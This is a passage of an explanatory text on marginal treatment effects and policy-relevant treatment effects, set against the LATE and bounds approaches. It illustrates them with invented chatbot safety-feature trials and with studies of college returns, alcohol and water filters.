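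The analyst can also use the graph of average outcome against take-up to test whether people select on gains that the analyst can't see. If the graph is a straight line, each new group of entrants benefits as much as the last and people aren't selecting on such gains, but if it bends, they are. Heckman and Vytlacil point out that ordinary statistical tests of linearity are enough to check this. A bend also implies that people had at least some idea of their own gains, or of something related to them, when they chose.

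Treated and untreated outcomes each have their own curve over resistance. The slope of E[Y × D | P = p] is the average of Y(1) at resistance p, and minus the slope of E[Y × (1 − D) | P = p] is the average of Y(0). In the strict-mode example, between the most willing and the most reluctant users, harm falls from 14.4% to 4% without the mode and from 7.8% to 3% with it. The willing users are at greater risk in both states, which cannot be seen from the MTE alone.

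*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) uses this separation to distinguish two reasons why workers on hourly pay might be worth less to a firm. The treatment is an hourly contract in place of piece rates, and the measure of resistance is the rank of a worker's reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they would accept the contract. The curve for each contract shows how workers' value to the firm changes with that rank, which reflects differences in who accepts. The gap between the curves is the MTE, which measures how the hourly contract changes the same workers' behaviour.

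### One curve, several averages

Every average effect that has come up so far is an average of MTE(u), and they differ only in the weight they put on each level of resistance. One more belongs with them. The *policy-relevant treatment effect* (PRTE) compares two stated policies and divides the difference in average outcomes by the difference in take-up:

PRTE = ( E[Y*] − E[Y] ) / ( E[D*] − E[D] )

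Asterisks mark the new policy. In the table, F(u) is the share of people whose P is at or below u under the old policy, and F*(u) is the same share under the new one. The last column uses the strict-mode curve and assumes that all users currently face the same incentive, with take-up of 40%.

| Estimand | Weight on MTE(u) | Strict mode, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | 1 at every u | −3.8 |
| ATT | Pr(P ≥ u) / E[P] | −5.5 |
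| ATU | Pr(P < u) / (1 − E[P]) | −2.7 |
| LATE of an offer that raised take-up from 10% to 40% | 1/0.3 between 0.1 and 0.4, otherwise 0 | −5.2 |
| PRTE of a policy that would raise take-up from 40% to 80% | [F(u) − F*(u)] / (E[P*] − E[P]) | −3.2 |

The ATT gives more weight to people with low resistance, because they take the treatment even when the incentive is weak. The ATU gives more weight to people with high resistance. A developer that used the LATE to forecast the new policy would expect 5.2 points of benefit per additional user and get 3.2, because the trial induced willing users to take the treatment and the policy would have to reach less willing ones.

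Instrumental-variable estimates also have weights. If an analyst uses P itself as the instrument, the weight at u is

Pr(P ≥ u) × ( E[P | P ≥ u] − E[P] ) / Var(P)

which is never negative and falls to zero at both ends of the range of P. The ATE, by contrast, counts the most reluctant person as heavily as anyone else. Heckman and Vytlacil prove that when P varies continuously and the MTE is not flat, no instrument whatever has the weights of the ATE or the ATT. Choosing a better instrument cannot solve the problem, although estimating the curve and reweighting it can.

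Their simulation shows how much the answers can differ. The simulated population has an ATE of 0.200, an ATT of 0.235 and an ATU of 0.157, and the simulated policy pays some people a bonus for taking the treatment.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| True PRTE of the bonus | 0.155 |
| P before the policy as the instrument | 0.201 |
| P with the policy in place as the instrument | 0.186 |
| Simple comparison of treated and untreated people | 0.173 |
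| Random eligibility for the bonus as the instrument | 0.155 |

The estimate from the valid instrument, which uses existing variation in P, is further from the policy's effect than the naive comparison, even though the naive comparison suffers from selection bias. This ordering depends on the parameters, but it shows that a valid instrument can be worse than no instrument if it estimates a different effect from the policy's. Random eligibility recovers the PRTE exactly because it randomises the policy itself. An experimenter who can do that doesn't need the MTE curve, which is for predicting the effects of policies that nobody has tried.

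### The same assumptions as the LATE

The LATE framework of Imbens and Angrist assumes random assignment, exclusion, relevance and monotonicity, but does not specify why people choose as they do. Vytlacil (2002), in *Independence, Monotonicity, and Latent Index Models*, proved that these assumptions are equivalent to the choice rule U ≤ P(Z) with an instrument that is independent of resistance and potential outcomes, so modeling choice this way requires no stronger assumptions.

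If P rises from 10% to 40%, everyone with U up to 0.1 still takes the treatment, those with U between 0.1 and 0.4 start taking it, and nobody stops, so there are no defiers. For the converse, suppose there are no defiers between any two values of the instrument. Then the group that takes the treatment under a weak incentive lies inside the group that takes it under a stronger one. An analyst can rank people by the smallest of these groups that contains them, and that rank serves as U. The pop-up's always-takers therefore have resistance between 0 and 0.1, its compliers between 0.1 and 0.4, and its never-takers above 0.4. An analyst can't learn the order of people within each group from a single pop-up.

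So a researcher who accepts a LATE has already accepted the choice rule, and objections to the realism of its single index apply to the LATE too. Heckman and Vytlacil prefer to call monotonicity *uniformity*, since it concerns whether different people respond in the same direction. They also stress that the framework is asymmetric, because it lets treatment effects differ between people in almost any way but requires an incentive to push everyone's choice in the same direction.

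The choice rule can be tested when there are several instruments. If a pop-up and a discount each produce take-up of 40%, the rule implies that they must have brought in the same 40% of users, so the outcomes of treated users should have the same distribution in both groups. A clear difference would show either that the two offers attract different people, contrary to the rule, or that one of them affects outcomes directly.

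The two traditions define treatment effects differently. Imbens and Angrist tie the LATE to a particular instrument. The Roy model specifies the choice rule, so an analyst can define a LATE between any two levels of resistance, including levels that no incentive has yet reached, and treat estimation as a separate problem. Estimating effects beyond the compliers requires assumptions that the LATE does not. The analyst needs either incentives that reach the relevant people or an assumption about the shape of the marginal treatment effect curve at their levels of resistance, and must also assume that the curve does not change with the policy.

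### How far take-up has to vary

Local instrumental variables recover the MTE only at values of P that occur in the data and have other observed values close by. If discounts move take-up between 20% and 60%, the slope identifies the curve between 0.2 and 0.6, but not for the most willing fifth of users or the most reluctant two-fifths. To trace the whole curve, P has to range from 0 to 1, and it has to do so within each set of observed characteristics unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

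Heckman and Vytlacil note that the ATE requires only the two end points of the curve, because it equals E[Y | P = 1] − E[Y | P = 0]. In the example this is 5.4% − 9.2% = −3.8 points. An experiment that forces strict mode on one group and withholds it from another supplies both end points. Incentives alone seldom do, because even a large discount doesn't change some people's choices. When the data don't reach the end points, the analyst can assume a functional form and extend the curve, or report a range of possible values. A technical paper by Heckman and Vytlacil shows that the width of that range depends on how much of the interval from 0 to 1 the data cover.

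Many proposed policy changes are small, and for these the *marginal PRTE* is easier to estimate than the PRTE. *Evaluating Marginal Policy Changes and the Average Effect of Treatment for Individuals* (Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil, 2009) defines it as the limit of the PRTE as the policy change shrinks to zero. It puts weight only on levels of resistance where some people are already on the verge of switching, so it needs no data from distant parts of the curve. It mainly requires an instrument that varies continuously. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as an ordinary average's does, whereas the PRTE's generally shrinks more slowly.

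Even for a tiny policy change, however, the average effect depends on how the change shifts P across people. If a policy adds the same amount to everyone's P, the weight at u is the density of P at u. If it raises everyone's P in proportion, the weight is that density multiplied by u and divided by the average of P, which gives more weight to reluctant people. Suppose half the users of the invented chatbot see a prominent button for strict mode, with take-up of 60%, and half see an obscure one, with take-up of 20%. Adding one percentage point to both groups' take-up brings in equal numbers of new users from each, with an average effect of −4.4 points. Raising both by 1% of their present level brings in three times as many new users from the prominent-button group as from the other. These users are more resistant, and the average effect is −3.8 points.

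Carneiro and colleagues show that the marginal PRTE equals the average effect on people who are indifferent between treatment and no treatment. It is the figure to compare with the cost of treating one more person when deciding whether to expand a programme slightly. It is almost no help in deciding whether to abolish the programme, for which the ATT is more informative.

### What must stay fixed

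A marginal treatment effect curve estimated under one policy can forecast the effects of another only if the curve is the same under both. Heckman and Vytlacil call this *policy invariance*. It requires that, among people with the same observed characteristics, the joint distribution of resistance and each potential outcome is the same under both policies. A policy may change who takes the treatment, but not the treatment's effects, people's outcomes without it, or how willingness to take it relates to its effects.

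Their standard example is a change in tuition fees that affects who goes to college but not what a degree is worth. This holds for a small change, but if a subsidy doubled the number of graduates, their pay would probably fall, and the return to a degree would be lower than in the old data. A discount on strict mode plausibly meets the same condition, changing take-up but not the potential outcomes. A redesign that makes the mode refuse less often violates the condition because it also changes Y(1), and a publicity campaign about the dangers of chatbots may change Y(0).

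People can also affect one another. *Endogenous Selection and Spillovers* (2026) estimates marginal treatment effects at different levels of exposure, meaning treatment in the surrounding neighbourhood. At average exposure, the estimate falls from 0.031 at a resistance of 0.1 to −0.036 at a resistance of 0.5. Moving from low exposure (the 10th percentile) to high exposure (the 90th) raises the estimates by 0.014 at both resistance levels. This increase is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in each estimate, which is about 0.02 or more. If the increase is real, however, a policy that expands treatment also changes the marginal treatment effects, and a forecast that holds exposure fixed will be wrong.

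The effect of an incentive that nobody has used before is harder to predict, because the analyst also has to predict P. Heckman and Vytlacil do this by expressing the new incentive in terms of an old one. For example, if no college has ever charged tuition, data on how students respond to differences in the financial return can still predict their response to a fee, provided that a dollar of fees deters them as much as a dollar of lost earnings. Similarly, a developer that has experimented only with discounts could forecast the effect of slower responses in strict mode if it knew what discount would make up for the delay. Heckman and Vytlacil regard the problem as intractable without some link of this kind. Applying the results to a new population is harder still, because both the curve and the response to incentives may differ there.

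### Returns to college

The best-known application estimates the effect of college on earnings. In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil use local instrumental variables to estimate how the return to college varies with unobserved willingness to attend. They find that the return is higher for people whose unobserved traits make them more likely to attend. This is positive selection on gains, as Roy's model predicts, so the average return among students overstates what college would do for people who don't attend.

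They also compare the effects of particular small policy changes with the conventional instrumental-variable estimate of the return to schooling. Some of these changes draw in students whose return is very low. An average return from an instrument could hide this completely, because it would combine students near the margins of different policies. The way a subsidy works matters for the same reason as with the chatbot's buttons. A flat subsidy and a proportional one attract different people, and their returns can differ greatly when the curve slopes down steeply.

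Although the return found for the next students under one policy was low, expanding college through a different policy could still have a good return.

### When an incentive pushes people both ways

Vytlacil's theorem implies that if monotonicity fails, the choice rule fails too. Software will still plot the slope of the average outcome, but the slope no longer measures anyone's treatment effect. Each point on the plotted curve is in effect a LATE between two nearly equal incentives, so defiers distort it as they distort any LATE, and they can even reverse its sign. Suppose a slightly larger discount on strict mode brings in 3% of users, whose harm falls by 4 points, and drives out 2%, whose harm rises by 10 points. The apparent marginal effect is then an 8-point increase in harm, even though strict mode reduces harm for every user.

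Sigstad (2024), in *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity*, works out which results still hold when monotonicity fails. His main case is courts that assign defendants to judges at random, where the treatment might be prison and the instrument is the judge's strictness. Monotonicity often fails between two judges of similar strictness, as with the officials who screen applicants for a social programme, but it is more plausible between the strictest judge and the most lenient.

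| Estimand, calculated from the MTE curve | Monotonicity must hold between |
|---|---|
| LATE between the two extremes | the lowest and highest values of the instrument |
| ATT among people whom the instrument can move | the lowest value and every other value |
| ATU among people whom the instrument can move | the highest value and every other value |
| ATE, by extending the curve to 0 and 1 | no values, if the extension is correct |

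The LATE remains valid because the ups and downs of the slope cancel. Integrating the slope from one end to the other gives the difference in average outcomes between the two ends, whatever happened in between. The same cancellation explains the last row, although "if the extension is correct" is a strong assumption there, because the extension must correctly predict average outcomes if everyone or no one had the treatment.

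Sigstad concludes that the analyst should skip the curve in such cases and calculate the averages directly. The LATE is the difference in outcomes between the extreme groups divided by the difference in take-up. Writing p_min for the lowest take-up, the ATT among people whom the instrument can move is

( E[Y] − E[Y | P = p_min] ) / ( E[P] − p_min )

and a similar formula with the highest take-up gives the ATU. These calculations need no continuous instrument, and they make the assumptions plain. They have a cost in precision, because the LATE relies on the few people at the extremes and ignores everyone in the middle. A developer that sends requests at random to one of several classifiers of differing strictness could use the same formulas.

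Ura and Zhang (2024), in *Policy Relevant Treatment Effects with Multidimensional Unobserved Heterogeneity*, drop the single ranking and let several unobserved traits affect both choice and outcome. In one of their examples, a person takes the treatment only if they clear two hurdles. A change that lowers one hurdle and raises the other will lead some people to start taking the treatment and others to stop. Strict mode would be like this if users had to notice the setting and also tolerate slower answers, and an update made the setting easier to find but the answers slower.

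With so few restrictions, the data usually cannot single out one value for the effect of a policy. Ura and Zhang therefore search for every combination of choice behaviour and potential outcomes that fits the observed data, and report the range of policy effects these imply. The exact search is difficult because the unknowns multiply one another, so they use an approximation that can widen the range but not wrongly narrow it. The analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions, for instance that a stronger incentive raises the probability of treatment within every type of person. In their numerical examples the ranges are often informative. They also find that an earlier method, which assumes monotonicity, can return an empty range when that assumption is false. An empty range at least shows the analyst that something is wrong, whereas an MTE curve can look smooth and still be meaningless.

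### Estimation in practice

Applied researchers usually have to assume a shape for the curve because they have too little variation to draw it otherwise. For example, *Efficient semiparametric estimation of marginal treatment effects with genetic instrumental variables* (Patel, DiTraglia and Burgess, 2026) examines alcohol's effect on blood pressure among 294,563 participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. The treatment is drinking more than 14 units of alcohol a week, which 53.5% of participants did. The instrument is a score built from 93 genetic variants associated with drinking.

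The researchers first estimate each person's probability of heavy drinking from their sex and genetic score, using a method that assumes no particular formula. They then regress blood pressure on sex, this probability, its square, and the product of sex and probability. The slope of the fitted curve with respect to the probability is the MTE. Because the regression has no term higher than the square, the MTE is a straight line, with the same slope for men and women but different heights. This common restriction lets the researchers pool the variation in the probability across the two groups. Without it, they would have to estimate each group's curve from that group's variation alone, which is quite limited here.

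Errors in the first step carry over to the second, especially at high and low probabilities, which few people have. Patel and colleagues therefore adjust the usual estimator so that small errors in the estimated probabilities have little effect on the result. In simulations with a very weak instrument, the adjustment reduces the typical error in estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU by around 40%.

| Effect of heavy drinking on systolic blood pressure | Estimate (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
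|---|---|---|
| ATE | 0.379 | 0.279 to 0.479 |
| ATT | 0.952 | 0.283 to 1.621 |
| ATU | −0.282 | −0.966 to 0.401 |
| ATT − ATU | 1.235 | −0.105 to 2.575 |

One standard deviation is about 20 mmHg, so the ATE is a rise of 7.5 mmHg. The raw difference between heavy drinkers and others is half that. The MTE falls as resistance to heavy drinking rises, with a slope of −2.215 (95% interval −4.331 to −0.098). The people most inclined to drink heavily appear to suffer most from it, which Patel and colleagues call reverse selection on gains.

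The evidence for the average effect is much stronger than the evidence for the pattern. The interval for the slope only just excludes zero, and the interval for the difference between drinkers and non-drinkers includes it. The ATE is so precise partly because the model assumes a straight line. The average is then the line's height at the middle, where most of the data are, while the ATT and ATU depend on its slope. At the ends, the line gives results that are hard to believe. Averaged over men and women, heavy drinking would raise blood pressure by about 29 mmHg in the people most prone to it and lower it by about 14 mmHg in those least prone. Few observations bear on either figure, so the confidence bands widen there. Even with a sample of nearly 300,000, the shape of the curve depends largely on the assumption of linearity.

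## A worked example and what one trial can say about everyone else

The UK Biobank researchers had nearly 300,000 people and an instrument with many values, and they still had to assume a straight line. A developer usually has less to work with, often a single offer that each user either saw or didn't. An invented example in which we know the whole curve shows how much such a trial can establish and how much we have to assume.

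### A guardrail that reluctant users need most

A chatbot has an optional guardrail. The developer offers it to a random half of users, and the offer raises take-up from 10% to 60%. The outcome is the number of users per 1,000 who have a harmful episode in a given month. At resistance u, the rates are

without the guardrail: 10 + 20u

with the guardrail: 8 + 4u

A positive effect in this example means less harm. The reduction at resistance u is 2 + 16u, which runs from 2 per 1,000 among the most willing users to 18 per 1,000 among the most reluctant. The willing users gain least here, whereas they gained most in the strict-mode example. This could happen if people in a crisis dislike being interrupted by a safety feature.

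Because both rates are straight lines, a group's average is the rate at the middle of its range of resistance.

| Type | Resistance | Share | Rate without | Rate with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 11 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Compliers | 0.1 to 0.6 | 50% | 17 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Never-takers | 0.6 to 1 | 40% | 26 | 11.2 | 14.8 |

The trial can never reveal two of these rates. Always-takers have the guardrail in both arms, so nobody sees the 11, and never-takers have it in neither, so nobody sees the 11.2. The developer sees only this:

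| | Guardrail off | Guardrail on | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 21 | 8.2 | 19.72 |
| Offer | 26 | 9.2 | 15.92 |

As in the pop-up trial, the 8.2 belongs to always-takers alone and the 26 to never-takers alone, and subtraction gives the compliers' rates:

compliers with the guardrail: (0.6 × 9.2 − 0.1 × 8.2) / 0.5 = 9.4

compliers without it: (0.9 × 21 − 0.4 × 26) / 0.5 = 17

The ITT is 19.72 − 15.92 = 3.8. Dividing this by the 50-percentage-point rise in take-up gives a LATE of 7.6, which is also 17 − 9.4.

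The remaining averages depend on rates that nobody observes. The ATE is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 7.6 + 0.4 × 14.8 = 10. If the developer extends the offer to everyone, 60% will use the guardrail, the ATT will be 6.8, and the ATU will be 14.8. A simple comparison of non-users with users would then give 26 − 9.2 = 16.8, which is larger than any of the true averages. Ten points of that gap arise because users would have had a rate of 16 without the guardrail, compared with 26 for non-users.

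### What would a mandate add?

Suppose the developer has made the offer to everyone and now considers making the guardrail compulsory. Mogstad and Torgovitsky call it *forward engineering* when a researcher first states the effect that matters and then looks for a way to estimate it. The mandate matters only to the 40% who still decline, so its effect per 1,000 users is

cases prevented = 0.4 × (26 − r)

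where r is the never-takers' rate with the guardrail on. This assumes that the guardrail works the same way for people who didn't choose it, and that nobody leaves for another product.

An analyst can get the 0.4 and the 26 from the trial, but not r. An analyst who assumes that never-takers would benefit as much as compliers will predict 0.4 × 7.6 = 3.04 fewer cases per 1,000 users. The true reduction in this example is 0.4 × 14.8 = 5.92, almost twice as large.

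The prediction could also have the wrong sign. If r were 27.4 instead of 11.2, the mandate would add 0.56 cases per 1,000 users. A guardrail that cuts off conversations about self-harm might have this effect if some people who decline it rely on those conversations. Every number in the trial would be the same, including the LATE of 7.6, because no never-taker turns the guardrail on in either arm, so running the same trial on more users would not reveal the difference.

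### Straight lines from four averages

*Beyond LATE with a Discrete Instrument* (Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall, 2017) shows how to estimate a sloping MTE curve from a yes-or-no instrument, provided that the treated and untreated outcomes each follow a straight line. Local instrumental variables cannot do this, because two levels of take-up give only one slope, which is the LATE. The paper instead analyses people with and without the treatment separately, which gives two points on each line.

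Andresen (2018), in *Exploring marginal treatment effects*, explains why four averages are enough: each one is the average height of a curve over a known range of resistance. In the guardrail example, users who have it on without an offer have resistance between 0 and 0.1, so their rate of 8.2 is the height of the line at 0.05. Those who have it on in the offer arm have resistance between 0 and 0.6, so 9.2 is the height at 0.3. The slope is therefore

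(9.2 − 8.2) / (0.3 − 0.05) = 4

For users with the guardrail off, the midpoints are 0.55 and 0.8, and the slope is (26 − 21)/0.25 = 20. Extending the lines gives 8 + 4u and 10 + 20u, the rates that generated the data. The analyst can then get r = 11.2 from the first line and predict that the mandate will prevent 5.92 cases. The prediction is exactly right because the rates in this example are linear in u.

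The method needs some always-takers. If the control group cannot get the guardrail, the trial gives only one point on the line for treated users, which is not enough to determine the line's slope. Denying the control group access rules out defiers, but it also removes the information the analyst needs for this extrapolation.

Brinch and colleagues also derive a test of whether the LATE applies to other people. If the treatment affects everyone equally, the two lines are parallel, and the difference between arms should be the same among treated people as among untreated people. In the example, the rate is 1 point higher in the offer arm among users with the guardrail (9.2 and 8.2) and 5 points higher among users without it (26 and 21). The lines are therefore not parallel, and the test rejects a constant effect if the trial is large enough. With 100,000 users in each arm, the 4-point gap between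 these differences is about three times its standard error. With 10,000, the gap is smaller than its standard error, and the test would usually miss it.

The test can also reject a constant effect when the effect really is constant, because it assumes that baseline risk rises in a straight line. Suppose the guardrail lowers everyone's rate by exactly 7.6, and the rates without it are 15.8 for always-takers, 17 for compliers and 26 for never-takers. Baseline risk now rises slowly and then steeply, but all four observed averages are the same as before, so the test still rejects. The analyst has to decide from other knowledge whether a varying effect or a nonlinear baseline is the more likely explanation.

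Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. The straight-line estimate of r is 3 × 9.2 − 2 × 8.2, so an error of 1 point in the always-takers' rate changes the estimate by 2 points. With 100,000 users per arm, the 95% margin of error on the mandate's effect is about ±1.8 cases. Using the LATE as the estimate of the mandate's effect reduces the margin to ±0.9, but that estimate is wrong by 2.88.

Brinch and colleagues estimate how growing up with two or more siblings instead of one affects a first-born child's years of schooling. The 2012 working paper uses records of 514,049 Norwegian children and two instruments: whether the first two children are of the same sex, and whether the second birth is of twins. The estimated effect is 0.165 years with the first instrument and 0.051 with the second. Both can be right because the instruments have different compliers. Having two children of the same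 sex makes a third about 6 percentage points more likely, and only parents who want a mix respond to it. With twins there are no never-takers, since even parents who wanted to stop at two now have three, so the twins estimate is an average over everyone who would otherwise have had two. The straight-line test rejects the hypothesis that the same-sex LATE applies to all families. More flexible estimates suggest that the effect is positive for some families and negative for others, and that families act as if they know something about it when deciding whether to have another child.

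Brinch and colleagues obtain those flexible estimates by combining families whose background characteristics, and therefore take-up, differ. In a guardrail trial, the groups might be adults, whose take-up rises from 10% to 60%, and teenagers, whose take-up rises from 20% to 80%. If the curves for the two groups have the same shape and differ only in height, the four levels of take-up are enough to fit a quadratic. That is a strong assumption, which here would mean that reluctant teenagers differ from willing teenagers in the same way as reluctant adults differ from willing adults. Without it, fitting a curve that bends requires an instrument with more values. With N levels of take-up, each line can become a polynomial of order N − 1.

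### Different curves with the same LATE

Before the LATE, economists often dealt with self-selection using the *Heckit*, a method James Heckman published in the 1970s. It assumes that the unobserved traits behind people's choices and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Many researchers came to prefer instrumental variables because this assumption seemed arbitrary. *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) shows that the assumption makes no difference to the LATE estimate in the simplest setting, which has one yes-or-no instrument and both always-takers and never-takers in the data. In that setting, the Heckit gives exactly the same estimate as the ITT divided by the change in take-up.

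The result covers every model of the form

E[Y(d) | U = u] = α_d + γ_d × [J(u) − average of J]

where d is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, and J is any continuous, strictly increasing function that the analyst chooses in advance. Choosing J(u) = u gives straight lines, and the inverse of the normal distribution gives the Heckit. For each value of d, the model has two unknowns, a level α and a slope γ, and the data supply two averages. The fitted curve therefore reproduces both averages exactly, whatever J is. The compliers' rates follow from those averages by subtraction, so they cannot depend on J either.

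The choice of J affects everything that the trial did not measure. In the table, each curve fits the guardrail trial perfectly.

| Shape of J | Always-takers without guardrail | Never-takers with guardrail | LATE | ATE | Effect of mandate per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckit | 8.35 | 10.65 | 7.6 | 9.96 | 6.14 fewer |
| Straight line | 11 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 10 | 5.92 fewer |
| Steeper among reluctant users | 15.8 | 18.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.04 fewer |
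| Much steeper among reluctant users | 16.4 | 27.4 | 7.6 | 4.06 | 0.56 more |

The forecasts from the first two shapes differ by just 0.22 cases, but that doesn't establish that the forecast is robust. Neither shape bends sharply upwards among reluctant users, and the data can't rule out a curve that does. Andresen found in simulations that conclusions about marginal treatment effects can be sensitive to the assumed shape. He advises researchers to choose it from detailed knowledge of what makes people reluctant in the case at hand.

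The models impose an order on the three types that the LATE assumptions alone do not. Because J always increases, the rate with the guardrail must either rise or fall from always-takers to compliers to never-takers. It is higher for compliers (9.4) than for always-takers (8.2), so it must be higher still for never-takers. The mandate can therefore prevent at most 0.4 × (26 − 9.4) = 6.64 cases.

Kline and Walters conclude that many disputes between the two traditions are about which effect to estimate. The common belief that selection models are fragile comes from comparing an estimate of the ATE, which depends on the assumed curve, with an estimate of the LATE, which doesn't.

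The equivalence breaks down in more elaborate models. One older version of the Heckit forces γ to be the same with and without treatment, which rules out selection on gains. In the guardrail trial, with arms of equal size, it gives an effect of about 8.2 instead of 7.6. Adding background characteristics in the usual way also breaks the equivalence, although reweighting the data can restore it. A model that allows for defiers can fit all four averages and still imply a different LATE, because the ratio no longer measures the effect on compliers.

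Kline and Walters use these discrepancies to check the model. If a restrictive model implies LATEs close to the instrumental-variable estimates, its predictions about other people become somewhat more credible. They illustrate this with an experiment that offered places in Head Start, an American preschool programme, to randomly chosen families. They divided the sample into twenty groups by the effect their model predicted, then compared each prediction with the group's instrumental-variable estimate. Differences as large as those they found would often arise by chance (p = 0.26). A developer could make the same comparison for a guardrail across age groups, countries or types of use. A model that fails this check is unlikely to do better for never-takers, but one that passes could still be wrong about them, because the comparison covers only compliers.

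### Bounds instead of a single forecast

An analyst who doesn't trust any particular curve can report the range of answers that fit the data. Charles Manski developed this approach from 1989 onwards. In the guardrail example, r is a rate per 1,000, so it must lie between 0 and 1,000. The mandate's effect then lies between

0.4 × (26 − 1,000) = 389.6 more cases and 0.4 × (26 − 0) = 10.4 fewer

The first figure would be correct only if every never-taker suffered a harmful episode as soon as the guardrail came on, which is implausible. The second is much more useful. It is the number of cases that now occur among non-users, and a mandate cannot prevent more cases than that. When harm is rare, this count puts a low upper bound on the benefit of a mandate, without any model of choice.

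Narrower bounds require assumptions, such as Manski's *monotone treatment response*, which here means that the guardrail never raises anyone's risk. Under this assumption, the mandate's effect is between 0 and 10.4 fewer cases. The assumption also rules out an r of 27.4, so an analyst who considers that value possible shouldn't use it.

*Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters* (Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky, 2018) gives a general method for combining such assumptions. The unknowns are two curves, one for outcomes with the treatment and one for outcomes without it. Each average in the data is a weighted average of these curves with known weights, and so is the effect the researcher wants. A computer finds the largest and smallest effects among all pairs of curves that match the data and satisfy the assumptions. Since the equations are linear,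 standard software can usually do this quickly.

When the instrument has only a few values, the search can often use curves made of flat steps without changing the bounds. For the guardrail, each curve needs three steps, one for each type of user. The two curves therefore have six heights, and the trial fixes four of them. The other two are the always-takers' rate without the guardrail and the never-takers' rate with it. Of these two, only the never-takers' rate matters for the mandate.

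| Assumptions | Cases the mandate prevents per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| None beyond those of the LATE | −389.6 to 10.4 |
| The guardrail never raises anyone's risk | 0 to 10.4 |
| In addition, risk with the guardrail does not fall as resistance rises | 0 to 6.64 |
| In addition to both, reluctant users gain at least as much as willing ones | 3.04 to 6.64 |
| Instead of the last, willing users gain at least as much as reluctant ones | 0 to 3.04 |

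As the last two rows show, carrying over the LATE gives a forecast of 3.04, which is the lowest possible answer if reluctant users gain more than willing ones and the highest if they gain less. The true figure in this example is 5.92, so economists who made their usual assumption that willing users gain more would wrongly treat 3.04 as the maximum. Evidence about why people decline the guardrail could be more useful here than a larger sample.

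The bounds also shrink when the question is narrower. Suppose the developer plans a slightly stronger offer that would raise take-up from 60% to 70%. If the guardrail never raises risk and baseline risk does not fall as resistance rises, the additional 10% of users would have an average rate of at most 26 per 1,000 without the guardrail. The stronger offer would then prevent between 0 and 2.6 cases per 1,000 users overall, and the true figure is 1.24.

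Mogstad and colleagues give a numerical example of how much each step contributes. The outcome is yes or no, and an instrument with three values produces take-up of 35%, 60% and 70%. They want the average effect among people with resistance between 0.35 and 0.9, most of whom the instrument can move. The true value is 0.046.

| Information and assumptions | Bounds on the effect |
|---|---|
| One instrumental-variable estimate | −0.421 to 0.500 |
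| Adding the simple regression of outcome on treatment | −0.411 to 0.500 |
| Splitting the instrument to give two estimates | −0.320 to 0.407 |
| Every average outcome in the data | −0.138 to 0.407 |
| Adding that both curves slope downwards | −0.095 to 0.077 |
| Adding that both curves are smooth | 0.000 to 0.067 |

Using all the averages narrows the range by about 40% compared with using one estimate, without further assumptions. The assumption about slope then accounts for most of the remaining narrowing. The conventional instrumental-variable estimate in this example, 0.074, lies outside the final bounds, so a researcher who accepts the assumptions behind those bounds cannot also use that estimate for the wider group.

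The same search can test a hypothesis by imposing it and checking whether any curves still fit. In the guardrail trial, curves with a constant reduction of 7.6 fit if the baseline risk curve is allowed to bend. The straight-line test rejected a constant reduction, so that rejection came partly from the assumption of straight lines.

### Offers of several strengths

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by reaching more users. Suppose a third arm of the guardrail trial gets a stronger offer, perhaps a discount as well as the prompt, and take-up rises to 90%. Under the rates in the example, the average harm in this arm is 11.72 per 1,000. Comparing it with the ordinary offer gives a second LATE:

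(15.92 − 11.72) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 14

This is the average effect among users with resistance between 0.6 and 0.9, who were never-takers in the original trial. It is nearly double the first LATE of 7.6, so the developer now has direct evidence that reluctant users gain more.

The bounds on the mandate's effect change just as much. Moving from 60% to 90% take-up prevents 4.2 cases per 1,000 users, which the trial measures without extrapolating. The guardrail's effect is unknown only for the last 10% of users, whose rate without it is 29 per 1,000. If the guardrail never raises risk, the mandate prevents between 4.2 and 4.2 + 2.9 = 7.1 cases, compared with the earlier range of 0 to 10.4. Without that assumption, the worst case is 92.9 more cases instead of 389.6. The harmful scenario also becomes much harder to believe, because for r to average 27.4 across all the original never-takers, the last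 tenth of users would need a rate of 76.6 with the guardrail on.

The third arm also gives a third point on each line, so the analyst can check whether the lines are straight, or fit curves instead. Kline and Walters show that a polynomial whose order is one less than the number of arms reproduces the separate LATE for each step up in the offer. A simpler curve usually gives more precise estimates, but they may not match those LATEs, and a large mismatch suggests that the curve may be wrong.

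Monotonicity now requires that everyone who accepts the ordinary offer would also accept the stronger one, which can fail if the discount makes some people suspicious. A discount large enough to persuade 90% of users could also change their behaviour directly, for example by getting some people to use the product more than they otherwise would. Varying something trivial is safest, such as the number of clicks needed to turn the guardrail on, but trivial changes may not persuade the most reluctant users.

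### Prices and stated preferences

With enough different prices, a trial can trace most of the curve. One design also makes resistance observable. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism to sell water filters to households in northern Ghana. A household states the most it would pay, and then the seller draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the household buys the filter at that price. Otherwise it gets no filter. The bid affects whether the household buys but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid its true value.

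Among households with the same bid, who gets a filter is random. Berry and colleagues describe this in their 2012 slides as a randomised trial for every bid. At each bid, the difference in outcomes between households with and without a filter is the average effect among people with that willingness to pay, so plotting it against the bids gives a marginal treatment effect curve. The analyst doesn't need to infer resistance from take-up or assume a shape for the curve.

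In the short run, the filters reduced children's diarrhoea by a third, and the benefit was similar at every level of willingness to pay. After a year, use had fallen, especially among households that had bid little, and both use and benefits rose with willingness to pay. The 2019 manuscript by Berry and colleagues reports that the long-run average effect was negative for households with bids below the median. A forecast based on the short-run curve would therefore have been badly wrong about the long-run effect of giving everyone a filter. The same could happen with a guardrail if reluctant users tolerate it for a month and then learn to work around it.

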